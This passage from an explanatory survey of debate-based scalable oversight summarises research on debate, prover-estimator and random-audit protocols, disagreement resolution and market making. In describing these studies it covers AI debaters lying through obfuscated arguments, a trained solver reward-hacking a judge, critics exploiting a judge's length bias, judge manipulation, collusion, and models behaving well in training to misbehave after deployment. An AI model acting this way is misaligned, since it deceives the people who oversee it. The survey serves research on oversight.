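Demski replied that the opponent might not cooperate. A dishonest debater defending 2 + 2 = 5 could leave the correct argument undisputed and offer a rival one: 2 + 3 is 6, and 2 + 2 is one less. If the judge questions 2 + 3 = 6, the debater supports it with another false sum, postponing the contradiction each time. Shah preferred rules that make each debater attack the other's argument, and suggested exploring both arguments in parallel if necessary, which would take about twice the work.

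They came closest to agreement on the worst case, in which every claim, true or false, has some counterargument that convinces the judge. Nothing in the game then distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones, so no way of scoring the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski conceded that his unequal scores help only under odd assumptions that make debate look hopeless anyway. He also concluded that arguing for an honest equilibrium, in ordinary debate or in his version, requires assuming that no convincing but misleading counterarguments to the truth exist. It isn't enough for them to be hard to find, because players in equilibrium would already know them.

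Both thought one could argue that if effective dishonest rebuttals exist but are hard to find, training might still produce honest debaters because it would find honest rebuttals first. But this argument is about convergence rather than equilibrium, and Demski thought it would be difficult to gain confidence in its assumptions.

### A judge with other priorities

Even a judge who is never deceived may not reward the best answer to the question. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Collman (2021) imagines two debaters who are asked for 2 + 2. Alice answers 4, while Bob describes a way people could immediately reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and argues convincingly that rewarding such output would be best for the world. A judge who cares mainly about consequences would declare Bob the winner.

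One commenter objected that the judge can read Bob's advice, act on it, and still mark Alice's answer as correct. Collman replied that the verdict also trains the debaters. He compared the judge to someone in a burning building who has asked when to have lunch. One debater proposes one o'clock and the other points out the fire. A sensible judge rewards the warning to get more such warnings in future. Skilled debaters would therefore learn to offer the most valuable information they can fit within the length limit, and that information will rarely have much to do with the question.

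The same commenter asked why this would be a problem if the judge is right to prefer the warning. Collman answered that it makes misbehaviour harder to detect. If good debaters sometimes ignore the question, a developer who sees one do so can't easily tell whether the judge had good reason to reward the debater or was manipulated. The developer also loses control over what the debaters practise, since asking different questions no longer produces different debates.

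Collman considers several remedies. Discarding the winning output doesn't help, because the judge still knows that the verdict influences training. Debaters might persuade a judge who always follows rules to abandon them. Limiting debaters to yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers would mostly solve the problem in practice, but would make the system much less useful. Collman is over 99% confident that the problem occurs under optimal play before judges who care about consequences, but much less sure when it would show up in training. The experiments on judge accuracy described below don't test Collman's argument, because the judge chose between set answers or marked an answer right or wrong.

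### Judge accuracy when nothing is hidden

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes one of the early hidden-passage experiments, for which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters could show the judge certified quotations from the hidden story. The consultant argued for the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise.

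*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises two 2024 studies that fit the pattern already described. Akbir Khan and colleagues found gains from debate when text was hidden from the judge, while Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak gains or none when no text was hidden. Some of the early benefit probably came from showing the judge the relevant passages.

The comparison with consultancy also made debate look better than it should, because a consultant with a randomly assigned side has to defend a wrong answer half of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a human study of simpler oversight methods, cites earlier work finding that stronger consultants make judges less accurate in this setup.

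*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removes both advantages. The judge sees the whole problem and a proposed solution. In debate, a critic may agree or disagree with the solution. In consultancy, the model that wrote the solution defends it unopposed. No model has to argue for an answer it would not have given. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The researchers measured the judges with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

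| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

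The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges did this less often when a critic was present, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Their critics were also no better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judges had little to learn from them. Since both weaknesses occurred in both pairings, the experiment can't show whether either alone would cancel the benefit. The 14-point gain on code fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge.

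Where debate worked, the main benefit was usually that judges endorsed wrong solutions less often. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct solutions hardly changed. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain, so the extra computation doesn't explain it.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of verdicts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a second opinion helps, but it barely tests the PSPACE argument, in which the judge's extra power comes from many rounds of narrowing down a dispute.

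Rebuttals may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. A weaker judge was easier to fool, but adding a rebuttal compensated for this.

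The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Maintaining peak accuracy matters more than raising it by two points, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured length. This made a true answer easier to attack than to defend, but the central claim requires the reverse. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters in some similar way.

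### Human judges

Results with human judges are more encouraging, but the gains are modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers asked the judges for their opinion beforehand and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. Consultancy did not help (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

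With two answers to choose from, 57.6% accuracy is not far above chance, and most of the improvement only brought judges from below chance up to it. When the researchers asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, the improvement was smaller and could easily have been random variation. Groups of judges did better, and their weighted-vote accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. In both experiments the consultant had an assigned side, so the comparison with consultancy again favours debate. The judges' improvement over their own earlier answers is better evidence that debate helps.

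Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall may be due to chance. These judges were already right most of the time, so debate had fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks swayed human judges towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right.

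### Letting the debaters agree

If judges struggle to choose between two skilled debaters, the debaters could settle the matter themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with two models that have given different answers. The models look for the point their disagreement depends on, and after each exchange they may keep their own answer or adopt the other's. In the debates used for comparison, they had to defend their original answers for five turns.

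The test used 620 sets of answers to difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. The judges were much weaker models, which got only 19.6% right by themselves. Average accuracy was as follows:

- 49.2% after debate
- 57.0% when the judge read separate arguments from the two models, with no interaction
- 62.1% after disagreement resolution
- 64.6% for the more accurate of the two models alone

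Choosing at random would have scored 50%, since one of the two answers was always right. The debates therefore gave these judges no useful help, and did worse than separate arguments. Disagreement resolution did better than both, but a developer who knew which model was stronger could have done even better by accepting all of that model's answers.

Jiang and colleagues also give a theorem that disagreement resolution is at least as accurate as debate if the judge is sufficiently weak and both models are reasonably well calibrated. The following argument omits small error terms. Let *q* be the judge's chance of picking the right answer when the models still disagree. Debate always ends in disagreement, so its accuracy is *q*. Disagreement resolution can end with the models agreeing on the right answer (probability *T*), agreeing on the wrong one (*F*) or still disagreeing (*D*). Its accuracy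 is *T* + *qD*, since the judge accepts whatever the models agree on.

If *q* is the same in both cases, then because *T* + *F* + *D* = 1, disagreement resolution wins exactly when *T*/(*T* + *F*) > *q*. When the models agree, they must be right more often than the judge is when choosing between opposing answers. The theorem assumes that *q* falls to one half as the judge's ability falls to zero, so with a very weak judge the models only have to agree on the right answer more often than on the wrong one. That is plausible for competent models that are trying to find the truth, but it's an assumption about the models, and a judge this weak contributes almost nothing.

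Calibration is supposed to guarantee it. Let β be the average squared gap between a model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with at least 50% confidence adds at least 0.25 to the sum, so the error rate can be at most 4β. (Jiang and colleagues state the bound using confidence in the true answer, but it fails in that form: a model that was certain of the wrong answer would have a β of zero.)

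In the experiments, β was about 0.1 when models kept or adopted the right answer and about 0.5 when they kept or adopted the wrong one. Weighting these scores by how often each kind of move occurred gives a β of 0.24 to 0.27 for each of the four models, so the calibration bound allows error rates of 97% or more. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions, but the bound doesn't explain why.

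The judge was just as passive in practice. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases. Jiang and colleagues report how often the judge accepted the shared answer only for GPT-4o-mini, which did so in 605 of 607 cases. Given the overall accuracy, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer about a third of the time, and the judge almost never rejected it. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge but did about 3 points worse than debate with stronger judges, as the formula predicts if *q* rises.

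Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would undermine both debate and disagreement resolution. In debate, the honest model keeps objecting, so the judge at least hears the objection, but in disagreement resolution the honest model may give way. GPT-4o changed its answer so readily that Claude Sonnet 4 largely determined the pair's results. A dishonest model that held its ground could win over such a partner, and the judge accepts nearly everything the two models agree on.

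## Debate rules for debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE result limits the judge's computing power but not the debaters'. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log *s* + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The debaters do nearly all the remaining work, which real models may not be able to do.

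### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this was a problem in practice. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and fixed several weaknesses in the rules along the way. They couldn't fix one weakness, which was that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In this kind of argument, called an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but only a few of the many steps are wrong and neither debater knows which.

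Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. In one version of the example, she divides the candidate factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so he has to guess. Alice then splits the range he picks into ten more. It takes over 300 rounds to get down to a single number, and Bob's chance of guessing right every time is roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

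Bob can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, and nearly every step that anyone checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect the lie about RSA-2048 to succeed, because Bob could explain that finding a factor is far harder than finding a mistake in the proof behind a primality test. Judges had no such clue with the physics arguments. To build such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. A debater with a wrong answer soon has a stock of plausible false claims to build on. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics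 question they were studying, though they give examples rather than a success rate.

Honest arguments were long too. In one that the researchers partly wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater. The researchers thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

Bob would find the false step if he had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with a feasible amount, debate can establish only answers in a class called MA, where every "yes" has a proof short enough to write out in full and check with a randomised procedure. The original hope was that debaters could show that an enormous argument could be trusted by exploring a small part of it. This limit is serious because experts can be justifiably confident of many answers that they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time.

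### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, is designed for debaters with limited computing power. The debaters start with a question and a plan for answering it, such as a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater, Alice, carries out the plan and writes down every step. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier results it uses, and Alice wins if the step is correct. If there is no plan, Alice can propose one and argue that it is sound.

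Any lie must be in a specific written step, so Bob can find it by redoing the work. Each debater does little more than carry out the plan once, and the judge checks only one step, however long the plan is. The honest debater can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

People may disagree about whether a step is right, so Alice also predicts what share of raters would agree with it. For example, she might exclude a study because of a methodological flaw and predict that three quarters of raters would agree. If Bob objects, the developer asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

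Small errors in these predictions could still add up over thousands of steps. The theorem therefore limits their combined effect. If the probabilities of the human answers shift by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most *K*δ. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*² but not with the length of the plan. With the constants in the written proof, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step.

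The main drawback is that a complete argument has to exist in a form people could check, and the debaters have to be able to write it all out. For a large software change, the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which is the burden recursive debate was meant to avoid.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to debates that examine only part of an argument. They call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator, because Bob no longer has to find the false step and only has to judge how likely each step is to be false. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims into a conclusion, and on a number ρ that sets how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then runs as follows:

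1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a random answer using Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random and applies the agreed rule, which gives a result of 1 (true) or 0 (false) for the claim.
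4. If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose he gave a claim a probability of 0.3, his probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.8, and Alice said "too low". She then earns, on average, 0.5 times the round's weight. The weights grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the opening reward has a weight of 1/256, and the later rounds have weights of 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

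To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. A human will judge whichever subclaim she picks. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 0.9 chance of being true. This is consistent with his view that her conclusion is false. If Alice says 0.9 is too low, she earns 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Under the original rules, Bob would have had to find the false subclaim himself, with a 10% chance of success.

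The general proof shows that for any Alice there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't exploit for more than a small amount on average. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination equally likely and repeatedly adjusts his probabilities where Alice could profit from them. A limited number of adjustments is enough, which also limits how much computation the final Bob needs. But each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure, and finding such a Bob is left to training (a later section describes an attempt).

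The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but this holds only if each step has very few subclaims. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99.

### Why honest arguments must be stable

Bob can use the same tactic against the truth. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can still say that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 off on each subclaim. If Alice supports the next claims in the same way, his error shrinks to 0.01 and then to 0.001, when the human judge exposes it. With the weights above, Bob loses 0.001 at the end for lying, but he avoided losing 1/256, or about 0.004, by denying the true answer at the start.

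The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires stability. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. A conclusion that needs all of its ten subclaims is only 10-stable, so rewards that grow by a factor of 4 grow too slowly to offset the shrinking errors. If every step is ρ-stable and Alice can correctly answer every subclaim, she can guarantee herself an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. An Alice who always answers wrongly can be held to a payoff of nearly zero.

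Bob doesn't need stability to defeat a lying Alice, so the protocol errs toward rejecting true answers rather than accepting false ones. An honest Alice loses if she has only unstable arguments for a true answer, even if both debaters know that it is true.

The equilibrium result requires Alice to be very reliable. With ρ = 4 and three levels, she will answer more than 95% of questions correctly if she can give a stable argument and can answer every subclaim that might come up, failing at each on at most about one question in 25,600. The equilibrium is Stackelberg, with Alice moving first, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

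The 2025 preprint defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the first version, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as distinguishing long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol doesn't do this for the original examples. It still rejects a proof that needs every step to be right, even if the debaters can quickly tell which part would contain any flaw.

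Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows, which is plausible if they are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a random check. Alice answers the question, breaks it into subclaims and states whether each is true. She loses if these statements don't lead to her answer under the agreed rule. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a random subclaim, which Alice must break down in turn. When the process reaches the last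 claim, a human judges it, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers meet this standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are lies. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 1/4 chance of finding a lie, without reading any of the papers.

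The sensitivity here is about 4, the inverse of that chance. Li and colleagues define sensitivity for any combining rule. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing all of its answers would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This minimum sum is the fractional block sensitivity. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false answers form a sensitive block, so Bob can sample a subclaim in proportion to the weights and find a false answer with a probability of at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. With 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and the sum is 66/17, or just under 4.

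Suppose that each paper's soundness depends on 99 further claims in the same way, and each of those on 99 more. Each run then has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a lie at the top, and 191 runs have at least a 95% chance of exposing it. Checking all of the roughly 970,000 claims at the bottom level would take about 5,000 times as many human judgements.

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to reverse the conclusion, and a random check has only a 1/50 chance of finding it. Over three levels, the chance falls to 1 in 125,000, so a 95% chance of detecting it takes about 374,000 runs. With a limit of 4, Bob can win without finding the lie by showing that the argument is too sensitive. An honest Alice also loses this way if exactly 50 papers support the claim. She can't safely claim 66, because 16 of those statements would be lies.

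Li and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many fuzzy judgements and would change if one of them were wrong. That seems right for a survey of the literature, but less convincing for a long proof or a security review, where one mistake may invalidate the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and leave only the rest to debate.

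### How the assumptions changed

A step is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, so the two protocols accept the same arguments, but with different guarantees.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob's task** | Find a wrong step | Give probabilities that Alice can't exploit | Measure sensitivity and pick at random |
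| **The honest argument must be** | Short enough to write out | Stable | Stable |
| **Honesty pays** | Whatever the opponent does | If Bob adapts to Alice's strategy | Whatever the opponent does |
| **The guarantee holds** | For every question | On average over questions | For every question |

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, and expect this to make training much more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would. Honesty is dominant for Alice because she always wins when she is honest and has a stable argument. It is dominant for Bob only in a looser sense. Random sampling beats any lying Alice with near certainty over enough runs, but in a single run, a Bob who happened to know where the lie was would do better to go straight to it.

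Bob's role has also shrunk. He doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true, and if the rule is as simple as a majority vote, an ordinary program could do his job. This removes the worry that Bob might be weaker than Alice or collude with her. But it makes the protocol closer to a random audit than to a debate, and the protocol doesn't use anything Bob might know about the subject.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the second debater, objecting that debate relies on two equally able models, at least one of which is truthful. In their scheme, one model proves to a checker that it carried out a computation correctly, provided that errors in a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result. This requirement is a special case of low sensitivity, so their scheme also assumes stability. They also cite a proof that no scheme with a single prover can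 work for every computation that relies on human answers, since the result may depend on all of them being right.

### The limit on any such protocol

Li and colleagues prove that unstable arguments are harder to check however the questions are chosen, not only under their own rules. Two worlds can differ only in how people would answer a small set of bottom-level claims, just large enough to reverse the conclusion. The checkers can't tell which world they are in until they ask about a claim in that set. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any way of choosing questions leaves some such set that the checkers are unlikely to ask about.

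After *m* questions, the checkers' chance of accepting Alice's answer can differ between the two worlds by at most *m*/ρ^*d*. In the example with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, the checkers need at least 58 questions to be right 95% of the time in both worlds. The protocol's 191 runs are within about a factor of three of the best possible.

The proof treats Bob and the judge together as the checkers, so it also counts any questions that Bob answers by predicting what people would say. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge could settle the same dispute with one question, but Bob would first have to work through nearly a million claims to find the one to challenge.

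This limit holds only if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the protocol can ask for judgements but can't use any knowledge of how people reach them. All the earlier theory of debate makes the same assumption. Dropping it can help a great deal. If the answers follow a kind of mathematical pattern called a low-degree polynomial, one of Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocols needs only a single question, but nobody has shown that human judgement does. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods could be adapted to people, since that would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgement, but they hope that a milder relaxation of the black-box assumption might work. They also raise the possibility of using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

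The theorems also assume that the box's answers are correct. In the random audit, if the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191 runs, so a single loss no longer proves that she lied. The developer would have to consider the number of losses instead. If the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, an honest Alice would lose about 2 runs on average and a lying one at least 5 or so. More runs, or several raters for each claim, would make these two cases easier to tell apart, provided that the raters' errors are independent.

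Repetition doesn't help if people consistently accept some kind of false claim. Alice can then rest her argument on such claims, and the judge will approve them in every run. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could still work if the human answers were wrong on some questions.

A commenter on the prover-estimator summary gave the example of judges who rate anything with a negative tone as improbable. Irving replied that debate is a quicker way to get the result of a huge human evaluation, and that a systematic bias can make that evaluation unsafe even without debate. He was particularly concerned about automated safety research, because people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work. If judges share that optimism, an exhaustive human review would be too favourable, and so would a debate that perfectly reproduced its result.

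## Market making: predicting where a judge's opinion will settle

A debate ends with a verdict between two answers. Hubinger, in *AI safety via market making* (2020), proposed training a model to predict what a judge would think after hearing every relevant argument, whichever answer it favoured. For a yes-or-no question, training would run as follows:

1. A model called M states the probability that the judge will finally answer yes.
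2. A second model, the adversary, writes the argument that will change M's prediction the most. It may query M while doing so.
3. M reads the argument, together with any earlier ones, and makes a new prediction.
4. The two models repeat steps 2 and 3 until M's prediction stops changing.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, *h*.

If *p*ₜ is M's prediction at step *t*, the losses that training tries to minimise are:

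M's loss = −*h* ln *p*ₜ − (1 − *h*) ln(1 − *p*ₜ)

Adversary's loss = −|*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|

M's loss is the negative logarithmic score, with the judge's opinion *h* in place of an event. It is lowest when M's prediction *p*ₜ equals *h*. The adversary's loss falls as M's prediction moves further in either direction.

Suppose M starts at 0.8, one argument lowers its prediction to 0.3, a second raises it to 0.6, and nothing else the adversary can write changes it. The judge reads both arguments and also arrives at 0.6. The adversary earns 0.5 for the first argument and 0.3 for the second. M's losses for the three predictions are 0.78, 0.87 and 0.67, so training pushes all of them towards 0.6. After enough training, M should predict 0.6 before seeing any arguments. The developer then discards the adversary and uses M alone.

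If the judge's final opinion varies from run to run, M's best prediction is the average. A prediction of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the judge will end up undecided or that the judge will end up certain of an answer M can't predict.

For open-ended questions, M predicts a probability for each answer the judge might write. Hubinger expects the result to reflect every potentially convincing answer, while a debate covers only the two that the debaters chose.

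### The market in the analogy

Hubinger derives the adversary's payoff from the case of a trader who buys contracts on an event in a prediction market, then takes an action that changes the event's probability. Influencing the event was a form of manipulation on Polymarket, but here it is the purpose of the scheme. Hubinger assumes no gap between the buying and selling prices, and a trader whose budget is too small to move the price.

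A dollar buys 1/*p* contracts on "yes" at a price of *p*. If the trader then raises the probability to *a*, the expected profit is (*a* − *p*)/*p*. A trader who can lower the probability to *a* buys contracts on "no" at 1 − *p* instead, and expects to make (*p* − *a*)/(1 − *p*).

At a price of 0.9, making the event certain earns about \$0.11 per dollar spent, because each "yes" contract costs 90 cents and pays \$1. Lowering the probability to 0.6 instead earns \$3 per dollar spent, because each "no" contract costs 10 cents and is then worth 40 cents.

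Because traders can profit in this way, a price should be stable only if it already reflects everything they could do to change the probability. Hubinger replaces the event with the judge's opinion and the actions with arguments. A stable price is then a prediction of what the judge will think after hearing all the arguments, even those that nobody has made yet.

This inference depends on the simplifications. Suppose the price is 0.9 but buyers pay 2 cents extra for either contract. A trader who buys and then makes an argument that raises the probability to 0.91 would lose money, so nobody makes the argument and the price stays at 0.9. A small budget also gives traders little reason to look for arguments that take a lot of work to find, much as a small subsidy does under Hanson's rule.

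Market making has no trading fees, but the adversary still has to search for arguments. M's prediction may be stable because no argument would change it, or because the adversary failed to find one that would. Hubinger also notes that convergence means only that no single further argument would change the prediction much. A flaw that takes two arguments to explain could stay hidden if neither has any effect alone.

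The adversary's payoff also differs from the trader's. The trader earns 27 times as much per dollar from the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 as from the rise to 1.0, but the adversary earns only three times as much. This can change which argument comes first. Suppose M's prediction is 0.7, and one argument would raise it to 0.95 and another would lower it to 0.5. The adversary picks the first, which moves M further. The trader would pick the second, which earns \$0.67 per dollar instead of \$0.36. The order might not matter if the process always ran until nothing changed, but it can matter when the number of rounds is limited.

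### Why the adversary must be myopic

The proposal resembles an earlier one by Katja Grace for getting the truth from an expert you don't trust. You can verify each piece of evidence the expert shows you, but you can't tell what the expert left out. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace suggests paying the expert every time you change your mind within a set period. The expert's most profitable strategy has to leave you with the right conclusion, because otherwise showing you the remaining evidence would earn one more payment.

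Hubinger reports that Paul Christiano eventually rejected Grace's idea because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into arbitrarily small pieces. Suppose a version of the idea rewards the liar, like the adversary, for the distance your opinion moves. You start at 0.5. If the liar shows you everything at once, you move to 0 or 1, and the liar gets 0.5. Now suppose the liar can divide the evidence so that each piece is equally likely to move you up or down by 0.05. You take 100 pieces on average to reach certainty, and the liar gets 5. If each piece moves you by 0.01 instead, the liar gets 25, even though you interpret every piece correctly and the liar tells you nothing false.

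Limiting the number of rounds reduces the payments but worsens the outcome. With ten rounds and pieces that each move your opinion by 0.1, the liar earns about 0.94 on average, which is still more than by showing you everything at once, and you finish without knowing the answer more than three-quarters of the time.

Hubinger's solution is to require a myopic adversary, one that considers only its payoff for the current step. It should immediately use all the information that pushes M in its chosen direction, since it gains nothing by saving some for later. The next step then rewards whatever pushes M back.

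Hubinger regards this requirement as an advantage. Debate also needs a form of myopia, because a model that cares about more than the current debate might behave well in training in order to misbehave after deployment. To check for this, an overseer must determine whether the model's plans extend beyond the end of the debate. With market making, the overseer only has to detect whether the model plans over several steps at all, which Hubinger suspects is easier. In his design, a person does this checking with help from M, even when M is the model being checked. He also attaches a copy of the adversary to each argument it writes, so that later versions of the adversary can question the copy and expose lies.

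Rohin Shah doubted that training would produce the right kind of adversary, and gave an example in which the question is how many of a large number of coins landed heads. Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 600 of them heads, and ten rounds. M and the adversary can see all the coins. The judge can look at only one per round, and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. If the adversary reveals a random coin each time, the judge will typically see six heads and four tails, and answer 501 (the six heads seen plus half of the 990 unseen coins). M's loss depends on the judge's answer, so M should predict about 501 even though the true number is 600.

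Each coin moves M's prediction by about 0.5 because M can't predict which coin is next, so the adversary earns some reward in every round. If M always gave the true number and no argument could change it, the adversary would earn nothing. Shah concluded that the adversary does better by being unpredictable, even if it counts only the current step's reward.

Hubinger replied that such an adversary isn't myopic in his sense. A myopic adversary takes M as it is and picks the best argument for that step, without considering how its own habits have shaped M's predictions. Shah asked how to train a model to reason this way. Hubinger suggested starting with a training method that rewards each step separately, which at least creates no incentive against myopia. Guaranteeing myopia would need some further constraint, and he said it was unknown whether his proposed oversight would provide one.

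Shah guessed that, in the coin example, training would not converge to M reporting the truth even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration. He thought one could prove convergence for debate, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. In market making the two payoffs aren't opposed, and the adversary's arguments also change what it will face at the next step.

### How large a question the judge can settle

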